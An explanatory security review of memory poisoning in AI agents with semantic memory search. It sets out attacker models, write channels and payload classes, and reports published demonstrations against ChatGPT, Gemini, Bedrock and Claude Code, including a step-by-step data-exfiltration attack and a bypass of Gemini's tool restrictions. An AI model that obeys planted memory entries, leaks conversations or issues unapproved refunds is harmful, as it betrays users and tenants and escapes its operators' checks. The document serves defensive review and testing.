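# Security review of semantic memory search in AI agents

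## How an agent's memory search works

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to plan a task and then carries out the steps with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. On each call it receives a block of text, the context, which holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool outputs the agent has collected. To learn a user's habits or continue a project over several weeks, an agent therefore needs memory outside the model. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a community that publishes software security advice, distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from persistent long-term memory, which is kept in external storage.

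An agent's memory store is the text it keeps between sessions. Many agents search this store by meaning rather than by keyword, which is called semantic search. This design has two security problems. Anyone who gets text into the store can influence what the agent does in later sessions, and if different users' notes are poorly separated, a search can return one person's notes to another.

### From a conversation to an entry and back

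Suppose that in March a user tells an office assistant to send the monthly sales report to the finance team as a PDF. The system selects this preference for storage and summarizes it in a short sentence. A separate model then turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The system saves the sentence, its embedding and metadata, such as the user's account, the date and perhaps the source, as one memory entry. The write path is every step from the arrival of the text to the saving of the entry.

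In April the same user opens a new session and asks the assistant to get last month's figures out. The request contains neither "report" nor "PDF". The system passes it through the same embedding model, compares the result with the stored embeddings and retrieves the k highest-scoring entries, called the top-k. The developer sets k. The system then copies the text of those entries into the context next to the user's request. The embeddings stay in the database, so the language model receives ordinary prose. The assistant prepares a PDF and addresses it to finance.

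Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, reduce such a system to three parts, (S, W, R). S is the store. W is the write function, which takes the context and produces an update to S. R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns a subset of the entries. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, arrange the same parts in order of time. In their account the user's input is a pair U = (q, d), where q is the question and d is any attached material, such as a web page or a document. With S for the store, the first session changes it to

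S′ = S ∪ W(U, S)

and in a later session the language model G answers a new input U′ with

y = G(U′, R(U′, S′)).

An outsider's way in is visible in these two lines. The attached material d is part of U, so text that the user never wrote feeds the write function. The later input U′ may contain nothing from the outsider at all, and the answer y still depends on S′. (The union sign covers additions only; a store that edits or deletes entries needs a further term.)

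The write function comes in two main forms. In some systems, such as ChatGPT, the model calls a memory-writing tool. In others, such as Mem0, a separate memory manager monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that this manager runs only after the agent has taken in any hostile content. Some writes happen without a request from the user, which is important to how outside content gets into memory.

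### Cosine similarity

Retrieval needs a number for "close in meaning". The common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one draws them as arrows from the same point:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ × ‖e‖)

Here q is the embedding of the query and e is the embedding of an entry. The dot product q · e multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ and ‖e‖ are the lengths of q and e when drawn as arrows. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For the query (1, 0) and the entry (0.8, 0.6), the dot product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Both arrows have length 1, since √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so the score is 0.8 / (1 × 1) = 0.80. A second entry at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.60 and a third at (0, 1) scores 0. With k = 2, the search returns the first two entries. Doubling the first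 entry to (1.6, 1.2) would leave its score at 0.80, because its length and the dot product both double, so the score depends only on direction.

The important point for a security reviewer is that this formula has no term for an entry's author, age or truth. A sentence gets the same embedding and the same score whether the user dictated it or an attacker wrote it. Only the wording of an entry affects its rank, which gives an attacker a reason to phrase it like the questions that users are likely to ask. A plain top-k search also returns k entries even when none are relevant, unless the developer sets a minimum score. Similarity doesn't keep users apart either, so if two people share a database, a separate rule has to restrict each search to entries that the person may see.

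### What the entries contain

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as the finance team's address. Experience memory records past actions and how they turned out, for example that the export failed in February and that splitting the file solved it. Procedural memory holds reusable sets of steps that the agent loads when a task matches, such as the routine for preparing and sending the report.

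They regard procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it directly governs what the agent executes, while the other two inform its reasoning. That ranking is sensible, but factual entries still need review. If the stored address of the finance team is wrong, a sound procedure will send the report to the wrong place.

### Four ways for memory to reach the model

Semantic search is one of several routes from the store to the context, and a single product may use more than one.

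| Route | What selects the entries | What an entry needs in order to reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic search | A similarity score and a value of k | Wording close to a later query |
| Selection by a second model | An LLM that receives the request and a list of entries | Apparent relevance in the eyes of that LLM |
| All entries in context | No selection; the system copies the whole store | A place in the store |
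| Search tool | The agent's own model, which decides whether to search and for what | A tool call, and then a good match |

A second model can account for details that a similarity score misses, such as a newer entry contradicting an older one. This requires an extra model call and adds a component that hostile text can mislead, because the selecting model also has to process the stored text.

Copying the whole memory store into the context works as long as the store is small. However, an attacker then doesn't have to get past a retrieval step, because everything in the store is loaded every time. The damage depends partly on where in the context the attacker's text lands. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a co-lead of its work on memory poisoning, describes a case that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer cloned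 a repository, let the agent help and approved the installation of a dependency. The malicious payload then reached persistent memory and, through it, the system prompt, whose instructions the model treats as highly authoritative. It could therefore affect later sessions in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The co-lead considers this the right fix for that path and leaves open how many other tools give stored context the same authority.

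An agent with a search tool may not search its memory during a given task. This reduces exposure, and a log can record each search as a tool call. Optional searching also complicates testing, because an answer may be harmless only because the agent did not search.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. Direct injection comes through the user's own input, while indirect injection comes through other content, such as a web page or an email that the agent opens. In both cases, the hostile text has to be in the current context. If the user starts a new session without that text, the attacker has to get it in front of the model again.

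Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into an agent's memory so that it influences later sessions. As Dash and colleagues stress, one successful write is enough. For example, an agent might read a hostile web page on Monday and save a false note that the user wants all exported files copied to an outside server. When the user asks for an export on Thursday, the search returns the note because it concerns exports, even though the page is no longer in the context and the attacker is not involved in the conversation. A planted entry is one whose content an attacker chose, like this note.

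The two attacks overlap, since attackers often use an indirect prompt injection to write to the memory, but they are different problems for a defender. A planted entry can contain no command, only an invented fact or a made-up record of a past success. Dash and colleagues report that defences which look for explicit malicious instructions miss such content.

Poisoning also has more stages at which it can fail. Pulipaka and colleagues require three things of a successful attack, and each has its own measure:

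- The write success rate is the share of attempts in which the system stores the attacker's content.
- The retrieval rate is the share of planted entries that a later query brings back.
- The use rate is the share of cases in which a retrieved planted entry changes what the agent says or does.

If each rate counts only the cases that passed the previous stage, the attack's overall success rate is the product of the three. With hypothetical rates of 90%, 70% and 60%, the whole attack works in about 38% of attempts. A high rate at one stage is therefore little evidence of how often the whole attack succeeds. Rates at the same stage also vary widely between models. In tests that Pulipaka and colleagues published in May 2026, the write success rate reached 99.8% on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the attacker's content only 15 times on a set of 200 cases about agent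 actions.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

There is no guarantee that a current model will treat text from the memory store only as information and never as an order. An LLM receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text. The system prompt, user request, web pages and memory entries all end up in that sequence, and Dash and colleagues note that nothing in its structure separates instructions from data. Developers can put markers around retrieved text and tell the model to treat it as reference material, and training can make the model more likely to comply. But the markers are tokens too, and the model may still not comply. LLMs have no separate channel for data, unlike databases, where engineers dealt with a comparable problem of hostile input by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database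 never executes the data.

A related weakness is that when a context mixes text from several places, the model cannot reliably work out which statement came from where. Memory makes this harder because the write step often rephrases what it keeps. A claim on a stranger's web page can become an unqualified statement about the user's preferences, with no trace of the page. Provenance, the record of where an entry came from and who or what caused the system to write it, would preserve that trace, but Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking it in current systems.

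Even a perfect separation of data from instructions would not solve the problem, because the user wants the agent to follow some stored instructions, such as the entry about the sales report. That entry differs from the false note about exported files in who was behind it, and an entry's text is poor evidence of that. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to record where each entry came from and enforce checks based on that record.

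### How OWASP classifies the risks

Two OWASP categories, from different lists, cover most of this topic. The first is ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published in December. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by a co-lead of that list, describes it as attackers poisoning memory, context windows or the document collections that a model draws on, to plant false knowledge or trigger risky behaviour "across sessions or agents". His overview slide, a release candidate, still has the name "Memory & Context Injection", which explains why both names circulate. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has a near equivalent called *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which covers the manipulation of an agent's memory and of a running conversation thread.

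The second category, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, concerns the search technology. It covers flaws in how systems generate, store or retrieve embeddings. Its examples include unauthorised access, data poisoning, the reconstruction of source text from embeddings, and leaks between tenants (customers, teams or users whose data a shared service must keep apart). OWASP wrote the entry for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's context. Semantic memory search works the same way, except that the agent itself adds to the collection while it runs.

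A finding that cites "LLM08" needs to include the year, because readers could otherwise look up the wrong entry. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the LLM list in August 2026, in which vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth, according to *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with the project. The article describes the category as covering the technology behind RAG, AI memory and semantic search. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from the security vendor Invicti, labels the category LLM09:2026, with its scope unchanged, and lists LLM08:2026 as Hidden Context Exposure, a different risk. Choosing between the two lists is less clear-cut, because a planted entry that exploits the search falls under both. A leak between tenants with no poisoning involved belongs under vector and embedding weaknesses.

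## Setting the scope and choosing the attackers

OWASP categories help a reviewer classify findings. To produce those findings, the reviewer needs a diagram of the service that shows which text can reach the memory store, who can write that text, and what the agent can do after reading it. The reviewer also has to decide which attackers the service should withstand, because most published attack results hold for only one kind of attacker.

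### A support agent for three organisations

In this invented example, a company runs a support agent for three customer organisations, or tenants: a shoe shop, a furniture retailer and a ticket agency. The agent reads shoppers' support tickets, looks up web pages such as a courier's delivery notices, sends emails and issues refunds. Tenants' employees have accounts and can ask it questions. A refund above £200 needs a second approval from an employee. The agent keeps its notes for all three tenants in one memory store, which it searches by meaning.

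A shopper sends the furniture retailer a ticket complaining about a wardrobe door. Further down, the shopper states as fact that their refunds need no second approval. The agent answers the complaint and saves the statement as a note about the customer. Three weeks later the shopper asks for a £900 refund, the search returns the note, and the agent may pay without a second approval.

The example resembles what security companies warn about. IT Pro's article *Trust your AI agents?* (August 2026) covers an analysis by the security company Forcepoint, which lists sources of planted entries, such as support tickets, and what the entries may contain, such as fake approval chains.

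### Drawing the data flows

The reviewer starts the drawing at the memory store and works outwards in both directions. The sources, on one side, are everything whose text can end up in an entry. Forcepoint's list includes web pages, shared documents, email footers, chat messages, knowledge base articles and PDFs with hidden text. For the support agent, a ticket's signature and attachments count as sources, as well as its main text.

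Some sources are easier to miss, such as tool outputs and messages from other agents, both of which *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, includes. For example, shoppers type the delivery notes in an order system, even though the system looks like a trusted internal tool. The agent's own writing is also a source. *MemLineage* (2026) describes how an agent reads untrusted text, summarizes it and saves the summary as a new entry. The drawing therefore needs an arrow from the agent's output back to the store, labelled with the original source.

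The same memory entries may have several readers besides the agent itself, such as a nightly job that merges old notes, a dashboard for employees and a second agent that handles escalations. For each reader, the reviewer notes which tenants' entries it can see. In the example, every search covers all three tenants.

The scope also includes the tools that the agent can use after it has read an entry. Email and refunds clearly belong here. The tool that fetches web pages does too, because an agent can leak private data by putting it into the address it requests.

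The last step is to mark each point where trust changes:

- A ticket enters the context, and a stranger's text now sits beside the company's instructions.
- The agent saves part of the context, and text that would have disappeared with the session now lasts.
- A search returns the entry, which looks like the agent's own knowledge because the ticket is no longer there.
- A search for one tenant returns an entry that came from another.
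- The model requests a refund, and a piece of text becomes a payment.

At each point the reviewer writes down which check the software makes, if any. In the example, if the payment software itself demands the second approval at the last point, no memory entry can remove it. If the rule exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, the model may follow the planted entry instead.

Company rules and customer preferences also need separate places on the drawing. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) assumes an attacker who can influence stored preferences and history but cannot write to protected policy memory. It hypothesizes that ambiguous wording lets an order pass as a harmless preference, such as an instruction to skip audit steps for a type of task. The refund entry works the same way, since it changes a company rule but looks like a note about a customer.

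Finally, the reviewer checks whether each arrow preserves the identity of the source. *Memory poisoning in AI agents* (Schneider, 2026) describes a system that stores summaries of emails for weeks without recording their source. If the agent later misbehaves, it may be impossible to tell which email was responsible. An arrow that drops the ticket number is worth recording as a finding even before anyone tests an attack.

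### Four attackers

An author of outside content can only put text where the agent will read it. Pulipaka and colleagues specify that this attacker cannot see the model's weights, the system prompt, the memory-writing system, the search or the contents of the store, and is absent from later sessions. Dash and colleagues add that the attacker cannot type as the user and does not know which model is running, but can read public documentation. In the example, this attacker is the shopper with the wardrobe, or anyone who controls a web page that the agent looks up.

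Outside authors differ in what they know. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of attacks that arrive by email, separates strangers from employees, contractors and vendors. Strangers have only public information, such as company websites, while the others know colleagues' names and current projects, which makes their messages more convincing. Both groups send messages that look harmless but contain hidden instructions, so a review can treat them as one attacker with two levels of knowledge. For example, a courier's employee who knows the furniture retailer's approval procedure would write a more convincing refund entry than a stranger.

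An ordinary user has an account and can send queries, but has no other access. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) uses this attacker and restricts the number of queries only through rate limits. The victim is another legitimate user whose session draws on the poisoned entries. At the furniture retailer, a temporary worker could be this attacker. Shoppers could be too if the company later let them chat with the agent directly, so the reviewer has to revisit the list of attackers when the product changes.

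Another tenant has legitimate accounts and entries of its own but no right to see or influence anyone else's. An example is an employee of the ticket agency who tries to read the shoe shop's notes. This part of the review also covers accidents. *PerMIT* (2026), in its survey of earlier attacks, describes how shared state can contaminate other users' sessions without any adversary. For example, the shoe shop's returns policy could turn up in an answer to a furniture customer simply because both shops have notes about returns.

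Someone with direct database access can add, change or delete entries without going through the agent. This access may come from a stolen password, a careless administrator or overly broad permissions. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found such a risk in a setup tool for Amazon's AgentCore platform. The tool automatically creates a role for an agent, and that role can give access to other agents' memory.

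### Which published results apply

A success rate applies only to the kind of attacker who achieved it. Schneider summarizes MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in December 2025, in which the attacker only sends queries. It reached a write success rate above 95% across the tested medical, shopping and question-answering agents, and an attack success rate above 70% on most datasets. These figures are relevant to the temporary worker at the furniture retailer, but they can't be used to estimate the success rate of the shopper, who never types into the agent. They also wouldn't apply if each employee had a private memory, because the worker could then poison only his own.

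| Attacker | Published work that uses this attacker | What has to be true of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Author of outside content | Pulipaka and colleagues; Dash and colleagues; *When Agents Remember Too Much* | The agent reads outside text in sessions that can write to memory |
| Ordinary user | MINJA; *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense* | Other people's searches can return entries from this user's sessions |
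| Another tenant | MemLeak, a test of leaks between users | Tenants share a store or a search |
| Someone with direct database access | Chen and colleagues (2024), on direct poisoning of a memory or knowledge base | The attacker already has write access |

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that MemLeak's experiments used synthetic users and traced the leaks to searches over a shared store. Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores from their study, so a low attack success rate in their tests would not mean that the shoe shop is safe from such leaks.

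Some results carry over from one row to another. An intruder who can write to the database can plant any entry that a shopper could get the agent to save, so if the shopper's entry is harmful once stored, the same entry is harmful when the intruder plants it. An intruder's success doesn't show that a shopper would succeed, because the agent might not have saved the same text from a ticket. The direction reverses for defences, since a filter that stops hostile tickets does nothing against an intruder who bypasses the agent.

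A few papers group together attackers with different kinds of access. *MemPoison* treats user input, tool outputs and messages between agents as possible entry points but rules out access to the database's internal interface. An average over all three channels would be of little use for assessing a service that has only one of them, so a reviewer should look for separate figures for each channel.

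### Demonstrations on real products

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, documented the earliest of the main cases on his blog, Embrace The Red. His post *ChatGPT* describes three ways he tried to make ChatGPT save false memories from someone else's content. A Google Doc that the user mentioned in a chat worked, and so did an uploaded image. A web page did not work at first, because ChatGPT read the hostile text but did not call its memory tool. Rehberger got past this a few times, for instance by having the page request an image and a memory together. A single document could create dozens of false memories or delete all the real ones. He reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

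In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a more damaging version, which he explains in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The saved instruction made the ChatGPT app for macOS load an invisible image from the attacker's server in every later chat, with the conversation in the image's address. OpenAI stopped the app from leaking conversations this way in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247, but Rehberger wrote at the time that a website or document could still cause ChatGPT to store arbitrary memories. A reviewer therefore has to find out which step of the attack a vendor's fix covers.

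Google's Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while it processed untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how Rehberger bypassed this restriction. His document led Gemini to write a condition into its summary, so that the memory write would happen only when the user next gave a common reply such as "yes". Gemini then treated the reply as the user's own request and saved the false facts, including that the user was 102 years old. Rehberger reported this in December 2024, and Google rated both likelihood and impact as low. Schneider finds the rating hard to accept because people give such replies in nearly every conversation. Google's view has some basis, since the user has to open a hostile document and continue the chat, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves something. But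 a support agent opens strangers' messages all day, and there may be no user watching for a notice.

Other companies have shown similar weaknesses in ChatGPT. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a shared file whose instructions ChatGPT saved and then followed before answering each later question. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, some of which could expose private information from users' memories.

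The Bedrock test that Unit 42 published on 9 October 2025 is the closest to the support agent, because its target could act as well as answer. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a travel assistant that ran on Amazon Nova Premier v1 and could book trips and read websites. It used Amazon's default prompts, and Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, was off. The attack went as follows:

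1. The attacker persuaded the victim to give the assistant a link. The page behind it contained hidden text.
2. The assistant answered normally. The hidden text was aimed at a later step, in which a model summarizes the session for memory.
3. The text imitated the markers around the conversation, so the model treated part of it as system instructions and copied the attacker's orders into the summary.
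4. Days later the victim booked another trip. The assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server, through its tool for reading web pages.

Each user had a separate memory, which confined the damage to one victim but did not stop the attack. Good separation between the three retailers would therefore not be enough to protect the furniture retailer from its own shoppers. Amazon replied that Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks gives effective protection, and Unit 42 agrees that the platform's built-in protections can mitigate this particular attack. Unit 42's result therefore applies to a minimally protected configuration, and a reviewer whose service has Guardrails switched on would have to repeat the test.

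The Claude Code case from the previous section, which Cisco's researchers call MemoryTrap, started with a program rather than persuasive text. The package that the developer approved included a script, which npm, a package manager for JavaScript, ran during installation. According to Cisco, the script overwrote every project's memory files and a global configuration file. It also changed the user's shell settings to turn automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it. In the version that Cisco examined, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude complied each time. With false security advice in memory, the agent recommended keeping a secret key in a source file that the whole team would share, and gave no warning.

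The package's author began as an author of outside content, but the script ran with the user's rights, which gave it direct access to the store. Controls on what the agent saves would not have detected it. Besides making the fix in version 2.1.50, Anthropic told Cisco that it regards the user on the machine as fully trusted, that scripts running as the user may change memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This boundary is defensible for a programming tool, as long as the company that deploys the tool knows it is responsible for checking packages.

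Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a single poisoned memory can reach other users and agents. But the published test shows persistence across one user's projects. Whether an entry spreads further depends on how a service shares its memory, which the reviewer can see in the drawing.

### Use outside the laboratory

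Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that businesses were trying to plant entries in the memory of ordinary users' AI assistants. Their websites had buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. It traced the trend to freely available tools, including a software package for adding such buttons to a site.

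Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. The opening of the same report gives the number as over 50 prompts, so the figure is approximate. It counts only attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many assistants saved the content. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The true number of attempts is probably higher, because a search of email traffic misses people who click such a button on a website.

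These links also make two of the four attackers harder to tell apart. The company is an author of outside content, but its text arrives in the field where the user types. Dash and colleagues explicitly rule out this kind of access for their attacker. A service that trusts everything in the user's channel would record the company's text as the user's own wish.

Microsoft's cases all involved promotion by real businesses, and Microsoft says none involved hackers or scammers. Researchers carried out all the data theft and agent takeovers in the product demonstrations. A reviewer can therefore tell a client that attempts to plant memory entries happen in practice, but has no comparable evidence that criminals already use memory to obtain refunds.

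### Ranking the support agent's risks

Reach and damage are a better basis for ranking such attacks than frequency, because nobody has reliable figures on how often they occur. Reach is the number of people and tenants whose sessions an entry or a leak can affect. Damage depends on the most powerful tool involved and on whether anyone can undo the result. The ranking below assumes that the second approval exists only as text in the system prompt.

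| Rank | Risk | Attacker | Reach | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An intruder rewrites entries in the database | Someone with direct database access | All three organisations | Very high: false refunds, leaks and lost records |
| 2 | An entry removes the second approval for one customer's refunds | Author of outside content | One customer, on every large refund | High: money leaves and may not come back |
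| 3 | An entry tells the agent to copy its emails to an outside address | Author of outside content or ordinary user | Up to all three organisations | High: nobody can recall the data |
| 4 | A search shows one organisation's notes to another | Another tenant, or no attacker | All three organisations | Medium to high, depending on the notes |
| 5 | An entry recommends a certain supplier as trustworthy | Author of outside content | Up to all three organisations | Low to medium: biased advice |

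The order involves some judgement. The third risk reaches further than the second, and the two could swap places if the emails contained medical or financial details. The refund entry ranks higher here because it leads directly to a payment, and because a small change in wording, to cover all of the furniture retailer's customers, would give it the same effect on every large refund the retailer makes. If the payment software enforces the second approval, the refund risk falls to the bottom of the table.

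The order of testing can also differ from the ranking. The intruder ranks first in the table but needs a password or an excessive permission before he can do anything, while the attack in the refund entry needs only a ticket, which any member of the public can send. The company should therefore start by testing what happens to that ticket from its arrival until a note is saved.

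## How outside content gets stored

The ticket about the wardrobe door can become a memory entry in several ways, and one service may use more than one of them. In a June 2026 study, Dash and colleagues describe four write channels. The agent may obey an instruction to save something, follow a standing policy in its system prompt, summarize a long history, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The researchers also identify nine weaknesses that outsiders can exploit through these channels: two in the model, two in the wording of prompts, and five in the software around the model.

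For each channel, a reviewer needs to know what triggers a write and who decides what the entry contains, because a control that suits one channel can be useless for another. For example, a rule against saving on command has no effect on a summary the software produces automatically when a session ends.

### An instruction to save something

In the simplest case, the agent reads a sentence telling it to remember something and stores what the sentence specifies, without judging whether it is worth keeping. Users want this when they dictate a preference. But the model can't reliably separate data from instructions, so a sentence in a web page or an email can have the same effect.

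Two software weaknesses add to the problem, and they also affect writes by policy and by compaction. All sources share one context, so a stranger's text can influence any decision to save. The software also typically saves whatever the model decides to save, without checking it first.

HERMES, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, may now be a partial exception. *Persistent Memory*, the agent's documentation from its developer, Nous Research, describes a scan that blocks entries with known patterns of prompt injection or credential theft. The version in the study may predate this scan. An invented fact would probably still pass, because it need not contain any such pattern.

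The reviewer should inspect the definition of the memory-writing tool, the log of its calls, and the sources that can be in the context while the tool is available. To test whether outside text can trigger a write, the reviewer can put a harmless save request in a test ticket and then check the memory store. The agent's reply is poor evidence, since Nous Research warns that small models often confirm a save without having called the tool. HERMES can also save in the background after it has answered, and turning off notifications doesn't stop these writes.

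### A standing policy

Many agents have a general instruction to save whatever seems useful. Any text that arrives during a task can then trigger a write to memory, and the model decides whether to save it and in what words. The main weakness is that the instruction is vague. Dash and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, the other agent they tested. Its system prompt asked it to save relevant or important information but set no limit that software could enforce. The problem is worse because the model has difficulty keeping track of sources.

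An attacker therefore doesn't have to tell the agent to save something if they can guess what it saves on its own. Public documentation can make this easy to guess. According to Nous Research, HERMES saves preferences, facts about its environment, corrections, conventions and completed work without being asked. A stranger could write a plausible sentence for any of these categories.

The reviewer should read the exact wording of the policy and note which sources may supply each category of information. For instance, a user's preferences should come only from that user. The reviewer should also check the configuration, because HERMES can hold new entries until a person approves them, but this setting is off by default.

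### Summaries of long sessions

Compaction means condensing a long history into a shorter text that the system keeps. A system event triggers it, such as the context filling up or a session ending. The compaction prompt and the model that writes the summary determine what the summary contains. Unit 42's attack on the Bedrock travel assistant used compaction.

Dash and colleagues find two weaknesses specific to compaction. Compaction prompts rarely tell the model to treat trusted and untrusted sources differently, so a stranger's claim can enter the summary beside the user's own words. Outsiders can also influence when compaction happens, because a long enough document can fill the context and trigger a summary while its hostile passage is still there. The model's difficulty attributing statements to sources also applies here.

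A reviewer should read the compaction prompt, find out what triggers compaction, and compare several summaries with the original sessions. The comparison should show whether the summaries keep phrases such as "the customer claims", since omitting them presents an allegation as fact.

Some memory systems process every session in this way, whether or not the agent considered anything worth saving. The *MemoryDojo* benchmark (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna. It added a hostile instruction to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. With untuned attack text, the agent carried out the instruction in that session in 21% to 25% of runs, but four of the five systems stored at least part of it in 98% to 99% of runs.

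An agent can therefore ignore a hostile instruction and still remember it, so a test of only the agent's immediate behaviour would miss most of these writes. The fifth system, Mem0, stored the instruction in 60.75% of runs, possibly because it uses an LLM to extract facts and drops some details. Tuning the attack text to the memory system raised Mem0's figure to 77.42%. All these figures include fragments and rely on an LLM judge, so they don't give the share of complete instructions in the store.

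*When Agents Remember Too Much* reports a similar rate for emails. In tests published in July 2026 with five agents and four language models, the average write success rate was about 98%, and the planted entries took effect in about 60% of cases. A rate near 100% is unsurprising when software keeps every interaction, so the reviewer learns more by checking what form the stored text takes and whether its source is still attached.

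### Procedures made from experience

Some agents add to their own procedural memory by turning a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. They do this in response to events such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a successful result. The agent itself judges whether the steps are worth reusing and writes them down.

One weakness is that the system saves new skills without inspecting them. If a hostile file led the agent to fetch a configuration from an attacker's server, that step can become part of the saved skill. The ninth weakness is self-improvement. An agent that revises its skills treats each error-free run as confirmation, but a harmful step can run without errors. Later steps may come to depend on the harmful step's output, which makes it harder to remove. Dash and colleagues don't list the shared context as a weakness for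 this channel, but the hostile file reaches the agent through that context here too, so it belongs in the check.

The reviewer should read saved procedures as a programmer would read code, looking at every address, command and permission. The reviewer should also check whether revisions need approval and how broadly each procedure applies, since a harmful step in a routine for "all refunds" does more damage than one in a routine for a particular supplier.

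### Commands and ordinary-looking facts

Attackers use these channels with different kinds of payload, the text they plant in order to cause a write. Dash and colleagues distinguish six classes of attack:

- **Explicit command insertion** places an order to save something in outside content.
- **Conditional command insertion** makes the save depend on a common reply from the user, such as "yes", as in Rehberger's attack on Gemini.
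- **Salience-driven compaction poisoning** repeats a claim, in the same or different words, so that the summarizing model treats it as important.
- **Policy-conformant fact injection** states an invention as ordinary knowledge of the kind the agent normally saves.
- **False precedent insertion** supplies a made-up record of a past task that supposedly went well.
- **Skill-procedure insertion** leads the agent through a task with a harmful step, which then enters a saved procedure.

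The researchers say the two command classes and the compaction class have a strong signal, meaning that the text contains features a detector could recognise. The other three classes have a weak signal. The strong-signal label fits compaction poisoning less well than the commands, because each repeated sentence may look harmless and the benchmark includes versions that blend into the surrounding document.

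An instruction to save something looks out of place in a delivery notice, but a false statement that a supplier has changed its address looks the same as a true one. Someone can judge the statement only by knowing where it came from or comparing it with a reliable record.

Attackers can also split a false claim across several entries. *MemPoison* gives an example in which separate messages mention a second deployment environment, its faster response and its web address. Each message is plausible on its own. The harm appears only when a search returns them together and the agent concludes that it should deploy software to the attacker's address. A reviewer who checks entries one at a time could therefore approve all three.

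### Results from MPBench

Dash and colleagues built MPBench to measure whether these payloads reach the store and affect a later session. It contains 3,240 attack cases, with 600 for each class except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. An LLM generated them from templates. The tasks include email, web browsing, files, calendars and running scripts.

In each case, the agent receives an ordinary task and outside content that contains the payload. After the session, an LLM judge checks the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The researchers then ask a related question in a new session and check whether the answer or action reflects the planted entry. They call this second measure the retrieval success rate, but it counts changed behaviour, so it combines what this report calls retrieval and use. It covers only the cases in which the write succeeded.

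Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings. OpenClaw had no channel for creating skills, so it has no result for that class.

| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence after a write | HERMES: written | HERMES: later influence after a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
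| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Compaction poisoning | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Fact injection | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill procedure | Weak | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates in each row gives the share of all attempts that influenced a later session. That share averages about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES, a much larger gap than the one between their write rates.

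Dash and colleagues attribute HERMES's more frequent memory writes to its more permissive policy. The fact injection results support this explanation best, because fact injection depends on what the agent considers worth saving, and HERMES stored the payload almost eight times as often as OpenClaw. Signal strength explains less, since OpenClaw stored false precedents, which contain no command, more often than explicit commands.

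The researchers attribute much of the difference in how stored content later influences the two agents to automatic loading. HERMES copies its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw checks its memory only when the model calls a search tool. But the agents also differ in many other ways, and the study didn't change one setting at a time. Testing HERMES with automatic loading turned off would show how much that feature contributes.

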